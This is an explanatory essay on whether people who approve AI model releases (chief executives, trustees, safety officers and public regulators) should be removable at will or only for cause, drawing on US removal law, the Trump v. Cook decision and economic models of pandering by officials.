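# Removal standards for people who make AI safety decisions: at will or for cause

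## At-will and for-cause removal, and the offices in question

A removal standard sets out who may dismiss an office-holder, on what grounds, by what procedure, and what happens if the dismissal was wrongful. Most standards are either at will or for cause. At-will removal lets whoever holds the power dismiss the office-holder at any time, for any reason or none, while for-cause removal allows dismissal only on grounds stated in a law, charter or contract. Legislatures have long had to choose between the two for regulators and central bankers. The same choice now arises for the people who decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release: chief executives of AI companies, the directors and trustees above them, the companies' safety officers, and members of public oversight bodies.

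Suppose a company cannot release a model without a safety officer's signature. Tests suggest that the model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the results are ambiguous, and the officer refuses to sign. The chief executive has read the same results and thinks the refusal is unreasonable. If the officer serves at will, the chief executive can dismiss them without giving a reason, appoint someone more willing to sign, and release the model the next day. Employment law may forbid dismissal for a few reasons, such as retaliation for reporting illegal conduct, but it usually allows dismissal over a disagreement about risk.

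If the company can remove the officer only for cause, the chief executive needs a ground, and disagreeing with the officer's decision is not normally one. The chief executive would have to argue that the refusal amounted to a listed ground, such as incompetence or neglect of duty. Under a strict version of the rule, they would also have to put the charge in writing and hear the officer's answer, and the officer could then challenge the charge before a court or an arbitrator. This process takes weeks or months, and the model stays unreleased during that time only if the officer stays in post until the dispute ends. If the officer has to leave at once, the release can go ahead, even if the officer wins damages a year later.

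Whether an officer can be removed at will or only for cause doesn't determine who was right about the model. A for-cause rule protects an officer who is far too cautious as well as it protects one who has spotted a real danger.

### The four parts of a removal rule

The label "for cause" describes only the grounds for removal. A full rule also specifies who can remove someone, what procedure they must follow, and what remedy is available if the removal is improper. These can matter more than the label.

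The power to remove someone may belong to one person, a board or a body of shareholders. A rule may also require a second body's consent before a removal takes effect. A US statute once barred the President from removing a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1926, according to *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Outside that constitutional setting, a rule can require consent whatever grounds for removal it lists, or if it lists none.

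Some for-cause standards permit more removals than others. Members of American regulatory commissions can usually be removed only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". *The Three Permissions* (Manners and Menand, 2021) reads this formula narrowly. On its reading, neglect and malfeasance are failures to carry out official duties faithfully, inefficiency means waste and ineptitude, and ignoring a presidential directive does not meet any of the three grounds. *Presidential Review* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2021) interprets the same words as giving the President a role in reviewing what the agency does. Career civil servants can be removed "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service" (quoted in Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026, *MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges*). This test appears looser. A manager could argue that an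 employee who keeps blocking releases on thin evidence harms the service, even though a charge of malfeasance would fail.

Procedure covers notice, a chance to respond, and who decides whether the ground is proven. US immigration judges are entitled by statute to at least 30 days' written notice, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that has filed a brief supporting the judges. An officer who is wrongfully removed may get reinstatement, money or nothing. For an officer who has halted a release, the most valuable remedy is a court order keeping them in post until the case ends. The Supreme Court allowed this for a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

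For-cause removal rules can work very differently from one another. In *The Law of For Cause Removal* (2026), Manners and Menand sort the for-cause provisions that American courts interpreted in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries into two kinds. Under "adjudicatory" provisions, the officer got notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and a court then decided for itself whether the alleged conduct counted as cause. Courts in many states rejected removals on that basis. "Admonitory" provisions only directed the executive to act responsibly. The executive could remove an officer without formal process, and courts declined to second-guess the reason. Often the only difference in wording was a short qualifier, such as a requirement that the cause be "satisfactory to" the remover.

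Suppose the safety officer's contract has an admonitory clause, which requires a cause for removal but lets the chief executive judge whether the cause is sufficient. The chief executive can write "loss of confidence" in a letter and remove the officer the same day, so in practice this is at-will removal. An openly at-will rule could protect the officer better if it required the board's consent, because the chief executive would have to persuade the board before removing the officer and going ahead with a release.

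### Other ways to lose an office

Removal ends an appointment early. An authority that cannot meet the standard for removal may still be able to get rid of an office-holder in other ways, which a for-cause clause often does not cover.

The simplest way to end someone's service without removing them is to let a fixed term expire and not renew it. Non-renewal usually requires neither grounds nor a hearing, so a short renewable term can leave the holder nearly as exposed as someone who serves at will. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the AI company's directors, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. A trustee who has lost the confidence of colleagues could therefore be out within a year without being removed.

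In early American law, according to Manners and Menand, an officer with a fixed term could not stay beyond it, and nobody could remove them before it ended, short of impeachment, unless a statute allowed it. For-cause clauses began as a way to give that statutory permission, so they allowed removals that the term alone would have ruled out. On the modern understanding, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026), a fixed term on its own might inhibit removal but does not prevent it. For-cause wording on its own is also weak protection. In two cases, from 1901 and 1903, the Supreme Court settled on a rule that such wording, without a fixed term, did not stop the appointing authority from removing a federal officer at will. These rules concern American public officers, and a court would not necessarily read a company's charter the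 same way, but they suggest that a drafter who wants real protection should specify both the term and the grounds for removal.

Abolishing the post is a more drastic way to remove an officer. Congress can disestablish a federal agency, reorganise it or give its powers to others, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies can do the same to a team far more easily, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether they have. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Transferring the officer is even less noticeable, since they keep their salary and perhaps their title while someone else takes over the decision about releases. A rule that protects only against "dismissal" does not prevent such a transfer.

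### Independence and accountability

Independence here means being free to act on one's own judgment without losing office for it. Accountability means having to answer to someone who can impose a consequence. Dismissal is usually the heaviest consequence that person can impose, so a removal rule affects both independence and accountability. A board can use the same power to dismiss a reckless chief executive or a careful one whose caution costs the company too much money. Limiting that power protects the careful executive but also, to some extent, the reckless one.

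Protecting an officer from removal doesn't bring an equal loss of control or accountability. A supervisor can still use budgets, pay and the power to overrule. Huq's *Removal as a political question* argues that removal often has too many drawbacks and is too clumsy to get a supervisor the particular policy they want. Dismissing an officer over one release means losing everything else the officer does, and the successor may be no more compliant. Published reasons, outside audits and questioning by a legislature can also hold officers accountable without removing them. A company could give its safety officer strong protection from dismissal and still require them to explain every halt in writing.

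An official can be independent of one party while depending on another. A director whom only a trust can remove does not answer to the shareholders for removal, but still depends on the trustees. Independence under the rules can also differ from independence in practice. The Congressional Research Service notes that an appointee with for-cause protection may still choose to follow the President's preferences closely, for political or policy reasons. Some people who serve at will, meanwhile, will refuse their superiors even though they can be removed for it.

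The political scientist Carpenter, in *Toward a Theory of Office*, describes offices as trusts directed toward service, which nobody may own, inherit or seize. On that view, the reason to protect a safety officer from removal must be that it improves decisions about AI, not that the officer is entitled to the job.

### The offices and their safety decisions

The table gives the usual arrangement for each office. Individual companies and countries depart from it.

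| Office | Main safety decisions | Who usually appoints | Who usually removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Final decision to release, restrict or withhold a model | Board of directors | Board of directors |
| Director or trustee | Oversees the chief executive; in some companies can halt a release | Shareholders, a parent foundation or a trust; sitting trustees may choose new trustees | Whoever holds the power to elect, within the charter or trust agreement |
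| Safety officer | Assesses risks; advises on releases or blocks them | Chief executive or another senior manager | The same managers |
| Member of a public oversight body | Sets, checks or enforces safety rules | Head of government or a minister, often with the legislature's consent | The appointing authority, within limits set by law |

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026 version) gives the equivalent decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Both chief executives answer to a board, and a board can remove a chief executive abruptly, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in November 2023.

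The people above the chief executive are chosen in less familiar ways. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, which is four of seven according to Stokel-Walker. A company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on the other seats. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's directors and trustees have a narrower formal role in ordinary releases. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer notify them of decisions, and need their explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems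 add little to risks that other developers already impose.

Safety officers differ mainly in whether they can block a release or only advise against it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A chief executive can therefore overrule an adviser without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts and interprets the policy. If a decision cannot go ahead without an officer's approval, dismissing the officer is the obvious way around a refusal, so the removal standard matters most for the officers with the most power. Anthropic commits in the policy's governance section to keeping the post, but does not specify there who appoints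 or removes the officer. The chief executive and the officer decide jointly, but if the chief executive could remove the officer at will, the officer could not reliably block a decision.

Public bodies could gain similar powers. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments should have authority to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Existing regulatory commissions illustrate how members of such a body might hold office. The Congressional Research Service counted 33 multi-member federal bodies with at least one full-time member whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The statutes for 16 of them contain for-cause provisions, with terms ranging from three years at the National Mediation Board to fourteen at the Federal Reserve. Most of those provisions have been legally doubtful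 since June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the one for the Federal Trade Commission.

### Why judgments of AI risk are contested

A removal rule is easiest to apply when everyone can see whether the office-holder did the job well, which is rarely possible with decisions about AI risk. The gravest harms, such as a novel pathogen designed with a model's help or a system that escapes human control, have little or no precedent to estimate from. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* labels most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory and open to substantial change.

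The tests give only partial evidence. OpenAI's evaluations measure proxies for dangerous abilities, and the company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better techniques may later draw out more. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has also treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out. People with the power to remove a decision-maker would disagree about whether this was prudence or a refusal without proof. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

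The costs of caution, by contrast, appear immediately. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) imagines a launch delay after the company has promised customers delivery and reserved computing capacity, leaving the finance chief facing a quarterly shortfall. Sharma suggests that boards model a 90-day delay before approving any launch, to see whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. When Anthropic delayed its next model to January 2027, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Investors do not always punish delays, and Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But one company's share price on one day is weak evidence of how investors would react to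 a safety officer's unwelcome veto.

Well-informed people also disagree about the same company. Twelve days before the reports of that delay, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement against the company by scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders, and described its attempt to build self-improving AI as reckless.

Later events also give a board little basis for judging an officer who halts releases. Suppose that each of fifty proposed releases carries a 2% chance of disaster. On average 49 of them would go well, so an officer who halted all fifty would look wrong about nearly every one, even if a single disaster would have outweighed all the lost revenue. Because the releases were halted, nobody would learn which ones would have ended in disaster. A board can judge its head of sales on sales, but it has to judge this officer mostly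 on the reasons they gave at the time.

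## How the threat of removal changes decisions about uncertain risks

A board that wants to keep careful officials and dismiss careless ones has to tell them apart, and their record of disasters helps it surprisingly little. Suppose a new official is equally likely to be careful or careless. The yearly chance of a disaster is 1% under a careful official and 3% under a careless one. (These numbers, and those in the examples that follow, are illustrations and not estimates of any real risk.)

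After one year without a disaster, the probability that the official is careful is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97), or 50.5%. Ten quiet years raise it to about 55%, and reaching 90% would take more than a century. A disaster in the first year is more informative, lowering the probability from 50% to 25%. But if the board dismisses officials after a first-year disaster, a quarter of the officials it dismisses will be careful, and about three-quarters of careless officials will go ten years without a disaster.

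The board would learn more from more frequent events. If near misses happened ten times as often as disasters under both kinds of official, ten years without a near miss would raise the probability that the official is careful to about 93%. But the official often helps decide what gets recorded as a near miss.

Without a record like that, the remover (whoever can dismiss the officials) has to judge them mostly by whether their decisions looked sensible at the time. Officials then have a reason to do what economists call pandering, which is choosing what looks sensible to the remover over what they believe is right.

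### A model of pandering

The economists Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), modelled an official who makes one decision in each of two periods. Each decision is between two options, one of which is right. The public believes that the "popular" option is right with probability *a*, which is greater than one half. The official knows which option is right, but the public doesn't. The public also doesn't know whether the official shares its aims. The official does with probability π, and otherwise wants the wrong option. Officials care about getting their preferred option and about staying in office.

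Maskin and Tirole's model compares three arrangements. The public can make both decisions itself, appoint a "politician" whom it can vote out after the first decision, or appoint a "judge" who is certain to stay for both.

Suppose the public does not find out whether the first decision was correct before it votes. If the politician values a second term more than getting their way in the first, they choose the popular option whatever they know, and the public re-elects them for it. The politician's expertise goes unused, and the public learns nothing about their aims, because good and bad politicians behave identically. On average the public gets *a* + π correct decisions out of two. It would get 2*a* by deciding for itself and 2π from a judge. The better of those two is never worse than *a* + π, so accountability is never the best of the three arrangements when politicians pander fully.

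A company safety officer who panders to the chief executive only approves what the chief executive already thinks. The company would lose nothing by letting the chief executive decide openly, and outsiders would then not mistake the officer's approval for an independent check.

Accountability works better when officials care more about the decision than about keeping the job. They then follow their own preference, and the public can use the choice as a clue to their aims, so it keeps those who chose the popular option and replaces the rest. In the model, this always gives better results than a judge, though not necessarily by much. With *a* = 0.6 and π = 0.75, a judge gives the public 1.50 correct decisions on average, a politician who follows their convictions about 1.54, and a politician who panders 1.35. Compared with a judge, the loss from pandering is four times the gain from screening.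 The screening is also crude, since with these numbers two-thirds of the officials whom the public votes out for an unpopular choice share its aims.

The results change if the public may learn, before it votes, whether the first decision was right. Suppose the official values the job four times as much as getting their way once. If the chance of such feedback is above 25%, there is a stable outcome in which every official makes the right first decision, even those who would prefer the wrong one, because the public might find out. Full pandering is also possible until the chance reaches 37.5%. Below 25%, the alternative to full pandering is partial pandering, in which officials with bad aims sometimes choose correctly to keep their jobs and everyone else follows their own preference. Maskin and Tirole show that the public does better under partial pandering than with a judge.

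Feedback on AI releases is uneven as well as slow. The model assumes that the truth is equally likely to come out whichever option the official chooses. But halting a release leaves almost no evidence of whether it would have been dangerous, so an official who stops a dangerous AI system can't count on later events to save their job.

### Wanting to look competent

The officials in Maskin and Tirole's model differ in their aims but all know the right choice. In a 2001 model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, officials differ in competence and want to look competent. In *Over-Accountability* (2014), the legal scholars Gersen and Stephenson give a numerical version that can be applied to a release decision. In this version, release is the right choice 60% of the time. Expert officials always know whether it is. Ordinary officials have evidence that favours the right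 choice 75% of the time. When that evidence favours halting, halting is right about two times in three, so the public would want even an ordinary official to halt.

If all officials followed their evidence, experts would release 60% of the time and ordinary officials 55%. A release would therefore raise the probability that an official is an expert from 50% to about 52%, and a halt would lower it to about 47%. Even this small gap can affect dismissals, because the remover must either keep an official or dismiss them. If a replacement has an even chance of being an expert, the remover does slightly better by dismissing the official who halted and keeping the one who released. The cost of finding and training a replacement may protect officials against differences this small, but it won't if the remover begins with a stronger belief that release is right.

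Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), in an article on this research, describes an "asymmetric burden of proof", in which later events must vindicate an unpopular decision but not a popular one. In the 2001 model, whether an official panders depends on how likely the public is to learn the consequences in time and on the quality of the likely replacement. Under some conditions, an official can even gain from an unpopular choice. The model takes accountability as given, as Maskin and Tirole point out, so it doesn't directly compare officials who can lose office with protected ones. It favours accountability where consequences emerge quickly and gives a reason to protect officials from removal where they don't.

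The same wish to look competent can stop officials from changing their minds. In another of Gersen and Stephenson's examples, experts get the decision right the first time, so reversing a decision shows that an official is not an expert. A safety officer who approved a model in March and sees worrying new results in May would have to admit a mistake to withdraw the approval. If they serve at will, they have a reason to play down the results.

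### How large a threat is enough

The effect of a threat depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose an official thinks halting a release is right with probability *p*. They value a correct decision at *b* and keeping the office at *W*, and halting raises the chance of dismissal by *r*. Halting is worth *pb* to them on average and releasing is worth (1−*p*)*b*, so halting has an advantage of (2*p*−1)*b*. Its expected cost is *rW*. The official halts only if

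(2*p*−1)*b* ≥ *rW*.

With *p* = 0.7, *b* = 1 and *W* = 4, the left side is 0.4, and a rise of more than 10 percentage points in the chance of dismissal is enough to deter the official. That threshold rises to 20 points if the evidence is stronger and *p* is 0.9, and falls to 2.5 points if *p* is only 0.55. So when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about the most serious AI risks usually is, a mild threat, perhaps just a chief executive's visible irritation, can change decisions.

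Higher stakes, by contrast, make the official harder to deter. If the official cares four times as much about this decision (*b* = 4), deterring them takes a rise of more than 40 points. Maskin and Tirole conclude from similar reasoning that the most important decisions should go to accountable officials, who are less likely to pander when they care a great deal about the result. An officer who believes that a model could help someone kill thousands of people may well refuse to approve it, whatever happens to their career.

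That argument doesn't carry over easily to a safety officer with a veto. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the official's decision stands, and the public votes on the official afterwards. A chief executive with at-will power can replace the officer before the release, so an officer who vetoes a release the chief executive wants loses the job and delays the release by only a few days. Unless a willing successor is hard to find or the dismissal causes a scandal, the chief executive will get their way whether or not the officer panders.

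The threat of removal also affects how much officials investigate. Maskin and Tirole consider an official who must spend effort or money to learn which option is right. Someone who will choose the popular option anyway gains little from knowing, so an official who can be removed is less likely to investigate than a protected one, and has more reason to find out what the public wants. The equivalent in an AI company would be an officer who commissions fewer hard tests and puts more effort into learning what executives want. An outsider who saw only the officer's decisions might never notice, because the evidence that would have justified a halt would not exist.

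### When protection is worth its risks

Protection removes the reason to pander, but it also leaves officials with bad aims free to act on them. A third calculation compares the two dangers. Suppose the remover's own view is right with probability *a*. An at-will official who panders, or whom the remover can replace before the decision takes effect, will be right equally often. A protected official reads the evidence correctly with probability *p*. With probability π they share the public's aims and follow their reading. Otherwise they work against those aims, and so pick the wrong option whenever they read the evidence correctly. The protected official is then right with probability π*p* + (1−π)(1−*p*), and protection wins if

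π > (*a* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

With *a* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.7, the public should prefer protection only if it is more than 75% confident that the official shares its aims. This threshold is quite high because the official in this example is only modestly better than the remover at reading the evidence.

If the official reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 62.5%. If the official's accuracy stays at 70% and the remover's rises to match it, the threshold rises to 100%, and protection is never the better rule. The case for protecting safety officers therefore depends on their knowing something the remover doesn't, or on the remover not using what it knows in the public's interest. There would be little reason to restrict removal by a chief executive who has read every test report and has no stake in the release, but few chief executives lack such a stake.

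The formula makes the harsh assumption that officials with bad aims always want the opposite of what the public wants. Most officials whose aims differ from the public's would still agree with the public on many decisions, which would lower the threshold. The formula also counts every mistake equally, so wrongly releasing a catastrophic model weighs no more than wrongly delaying a harmless one.

### When the remover gains from release

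Maskin and Tirole model voters who want the right decision but lack information. They chose elections partly because modelling appointed officials would also have required modelling their supervisors' motives. Pandering to supervisors is fairly common. *Motivating Careerists* (2020) gives the example of Chinese local officials who launch reforms mainly to look progressive to their superiors. But unlike those voters, a supervisor may know which option is right for the public and still want the other one.

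A chief executive with a stake in revenue may gain from a release whose harms would fall mostly on people outside the company. In the calculation above, *a* must then measure how often the remover's choice is right for the public, which may be much lower than how often the remover understands the evidence. In the deterrence formula, *r* becomes larger for a halt than for a release. Prevention can also be neglected when the remover isn't greedy. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows how fully rational voters can re-elect incumbents at very high rates while knowing that those incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters. The voters in its model are unsure of the politicians' motives, but they may still care about prevention, and *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* found strong support for it in surveys.

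Maskin and Tirole also analyze a case that helps with the problem of harm to outsiders, in which a majority always gains from one option and a minority may suffer badly from it. Here, the company corresponds to the majority and the people exposed to its models to the minority. In the example below, 98% of proposed releases are good for society, worth 1 each, and the other 2% do serious net harm. A remover who profits from every release approves them all. Some protected officials also approve everything, over-cautious ones halt everything, and balanced ones halt only the harmful 2%. The table gives the average value to society of each proposed release.

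| Net harm from a bad release | Protected officials: approve all / over-cautious / balanced | Remover's choice prevails | Protected official decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% / 20% / 50% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 30% / 20% / 50% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 30% / 50% / 20% | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 30% / 50% / 20% | −1.02 | −0.11 |

The case for protecting officials from removal gets stronger as the harm from a bad release grows, and weaker as the share of over-cautious officials grows. Once a bad release does more than 49 times as much harm as a good one does good, approving everything is worse for society than approving nothing, and protection is better whatever the mix of officials (unless all of them would approve everything anyway). Below that point, a company could reasonably argue that protecting an over-cautious safety officer would do the public more harm than good. The table favors protection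 in one respect, because its balanced officials never miss a harmful release or halt a good one, which no existing method of testing models allows.

People who agree about incentives can therefore still disagree about removal rules because they disagree about AI risk. For example, one person may think the worst outcome is a few months of embarrassment and some lawsuits, which is the case in the first row, while another thinks it is a pandemic, which is the case in the last row or well beyond it.

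### When the official is too cautious

Over-caution is the best practical argument for at-will removal. In the mix shown in the first two rows of the table, only 20% of officials are over-cautious, but they halt every release, while the balanced 50% halt one in fifty. About 95% of halts therefore come from over-cautious officials. On these numbers, a chief executive who suspects an official's judgment after a halt is usually right.

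Dismissing the officer after a single halt would still be a mistake if the remaining 5% of halts prevent something terrible. The remover would learn much more by waiting. If the risks of consecutive releases were unrelated, a balanced officer would halt two in a row only once in 2,500 pairs, so even a short run of halts would almost certainly identify an over-cautious officer. In practice, consecutive models often share abilities and dangers, so a whole series of halts can be justified. Even so, a remover can learn about excessive caution from an officer's halts much faster than it can learn about carelessness from years without an incident. The remover could protect an officer from removal over any one decision and still review the whole record at the end of a term.

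Over-caution can come from the threat of removal as well as from the official's temperament. Gersen and Stephenson imagine a transport secretary deciding whether to require a safety device in cars. The secretary is equally likely to be public-spirited or captured by the industry, and a captured one never requires the device. The device is worth requiring half the time. If a public-spirited secretary always made the right decision, there would be a two-thirds probability that a secretary who didn't require the device was captured. To avoid that suspicion, a public-spirited secretary who wants to keep the job may require the device even when it isn't worth requiring. If public-spirited secretaries always require it, the share of correct decisions across both types falls from 75% to 50%.

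An AI regulator who answers to a suspicious legislature could be in the same position, because every approval would look like a favour to the companies. Protection from removal would make that regulator less cautious. Gersen and Stephenson also describe "posturing", in which officials take bold action to look like experts, since only an expert would have grounds for it. In their example, the routine option is right 80% of the time, and only experts can tell when it isn't. If everyone acted on what they knew, an official who took the extraordinary option would look certain to be an expert, while one who took the routine option would have only a 44% chance of being one. A safety officer might occasionally halt a harmless model to impress a board that admires vigilance.

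The right removal rule for an over-cautious official depends on why the official is cautious. At-will removal can get rid of someone who would be over-cautious in any job, but it makes the problem worse if the official is halting releases to please or reassure whoever can remove them.

### The case for each standard

The case for at-will removal is strongest where appointments are unreliable. Interviews can't fully reveal an officer's aims or judgment, and some candidates will hide their aims. Under a for-cause rule, an officer who proves consistently poor at weighing evidence may stay for years without committing misconduct. Maskin and Tirole's model covers only hidden aims, since all its officials know the right answer. In the model, the power to remove lets the public replace some officials who don't share its aims. If the public gets some feedback on decisions, that power also makes such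 officials behave better while they remain.

Better evaluation strengthens the case for at-will removal. Maskin and Tirole suggest independent evaluation boards to raise the chance that the public learns whether a decision was right, and note that better measurement helps only if the person being measured can lose something. If outside testers could show within weeks whether an officer had misjudged a model, at-will removal would look much more attractive than it does when the remover has only its own hunches. Maskin and Tirole tentatively add that the evaluators should be protected, because an accountable evaluator might pander too.

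Officers' decisions also depend on what they expect to be removed for. According to Fox and Shotts, in *Delegates or trustees*, voters who select mainly on competence encourage politicians to use their own judgment, while voters who select on shared policy preferences encourage them to do as the voters wish. A chief executive could promise to dismiss safety officers for incompetence and never for disagreement, and an officer who believed the promise would have less reason to pander. But an officer who can be removed at will cannot enforce the promise, and the chief executive will be most tempted to break it when a lucrative release is waiting for the officer's approval. A for-cause clause can make the promise binding, provided that someone other than the chief executive judges whether there was cause.

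The case for protection from removal is strongest when the right decision is likely to be unpopular with the remover and slow to prove itself. Maskin and Tirole find protection most desirable when the public is poorly informed about the right option, when the answer is hard to learn, and when feedback is slow. The last two conditions fit decisions about dangerous abilities in new AI models well. Poor information is more of a problem with a legislature or shareholders than with a technically expert chief executive, but in the chief executive's case harms to people outside the company provide a separate argument for protection. Maskin and Tirole's finding about very important decisions weighs against protection, but much less so if the remover can replace the official before the decision takes effect.

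Maskin and Tirole also argue that protected officials should have less discretion than accountable ones, because the public can't learn from a protected official's choices and then replace them. A safety officer might therefore be protected when deciding whether a model meets a published threshold, but have no general power over the company's research. *The Unelected Hand* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) similarly finds that when unelected bureaucrats share decisions with politicians, an intermediate amount of bureaucratic influence can be best for voters. Considerable influence removes good politicians' incentive to pander, but too much lets bad bureaucrats do harm. A company might get a similar effect by letting a protected officer delay a release and publish reasons, and letting the board overrule the officer but not dismiss them for doing so.

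## What counts as cause when people disagree about risk

If a board may overrule a protected safety officer but not dismiss them for the decision, it could still dismiss them and give a different reason. The protection therefore depends on how cause is defined. The usual American wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Manners and Menand point out that neither Congress nor the courts have defined it.

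### Inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance

Neglect of duty means failing to do what the office requires. A member of an AI oversight board would neglect their duty by voting on a model without reading an evaluation the law requires them to read. Malfeasance means abusing the office, for example by taking a developer's money or altering a test result. Inefficiency, which Manners and Menand read as waste and ineptitude, might cover a member who leaves applications undecided for months or can't understand a test report.

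Manners and Menand don't count ignoring a presidential directive as any of the three grounds. They argue that their reading doesn't conflict with the President's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, because the President can still remove anyone who is unfaithful or incompetent. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Trump v. Cook*, called the formula "relatively deferential" to the President, citing a 2021 Supreme Court decision.

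Policy disagreement is easier to classify than poor judgment. Even the Trump administration conceded in *Trump v. Cook* that a "mere policy disagreement" is not cause, although the clause in that case lists no grounds. Ineptitude seems to include at least the worst judgment, and Cook's own lawyers described the three terms as kinds of poor performance in office. In an 1893 case that Thomas cites, a Michigan court counted "want of discretion" (an old phrase for poor judgment) among the things that show an officer to be unfit.

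In decisions about AI risk, policy and judgment are hard to separate. Suppose a member halts a model because they put the chance of a disaster at 2%. If the President agrees with that figure but would accept the risk for the economy's sake, the two disagree about policy, and the halt isn't cause for removal. If the President's advisers put the chance at 0.01%, they are accusing the member of misreading the evidence, and a bad enough misreading might be ineptitude. A President who wants to remove the member can present a disagreement about acceptable risk as a complaint about competence. A legislature could make that harder by writing the acceptable level of risk into law. Members who applied a different limit would then be failing in a duty, and the remaining disputes would be about the risk estimate.

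### Trump v. Cook

The leading recent decision on the meaning of cause concerns Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose fourteen-year term runs until 2038. The President may remove a governor "for cause", but the statute doesn't specify grounds or a procedure.

On 20 August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, William Pulte, published a letter accusing Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve. According to Thomas's dissent, Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan and, 14 days later, a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia, and told each lender that the property would be her main home. President Trump demanded her resignation on social media less than half an hour after Pulte posted the letter, and sent a letter dismissing her five days later. Cook denies wrongdoing, and her lawyers call the Georgia entry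 an inadvertent mistake, according to The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Prosecutors had not charged her by November 2026. Cook called the accusation a "manufactured pretext" for removing her because of her votes on interest rates, in a statement quoted in Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*.

Cook sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and on 29 June 2026 the Court refused by five votes to four. Because the request was for temporary relief, the majority considered whether the government was likely to win its legal arguments and made no finding about the mortgages.

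The government defined cause as any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, including doubts about integrity. The majority found this too lenient because the old cases behind the government's dictionary definition required a cause to be "substantial, reasonable and just". Cook argued that cause meant only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility for the office, so private conduct before her appointment could never count. The majority found this too stringent because the statute refers to cause in general and doesn't adopt the grounds in other laws. This suggests that a board whose law lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance could be better protected than the Federal Reserve, provided the list is valid.

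The majority didn't fully define cause, but it required a "substantial threshold", which depends at least partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the stated cause really shows "unfitness for the place" or is an attempt to get a "more congenial" replacement. The majority reasoned that under a weaker test, any past or present misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would vote with that in mind. Economists' models of pandering predict much the same behavior.

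The majority derived this threshold from the Federal Reserve's unusual history, so another body can't assume it would get the same one. But in some of the older cases the majority relied on, courts considered the nature of the service and the duties of the office. A court could reason from those cases that an office created to resist commercial or political pressure also needs a high threshold.

### Notice, court review and staying in office

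The majority decided the case on procedure. It held that an officer with a fixed term, removable only for cause, must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before removal. It took this rule from the same 1901 and 1903 cases in which the Court had let the government remove officers without fixed terms. Cook was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. She had no right to a trial or a meeting with the President, and written submissions could be enough. The government argued that Trump's social media post had given her notice, but the post neither set out a clear charge nor invited a reply.

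The government also argued that only the President could decide whether cause existed. The majority held that courts can review the President's decision, although their review is "deferential".

A right to court review would protect an officer much less if the officer had to leave during the case. The government said that a court could at most award back pay afterwards. The majority held that a court can keep a governor in office during the lawsuit if the governor meets the ordinary requirements for a preliminary injunction, which include a likelihood of winning. The majority said that some courts could historically protect the person occupying an office while other courts decided who was entitled to it.

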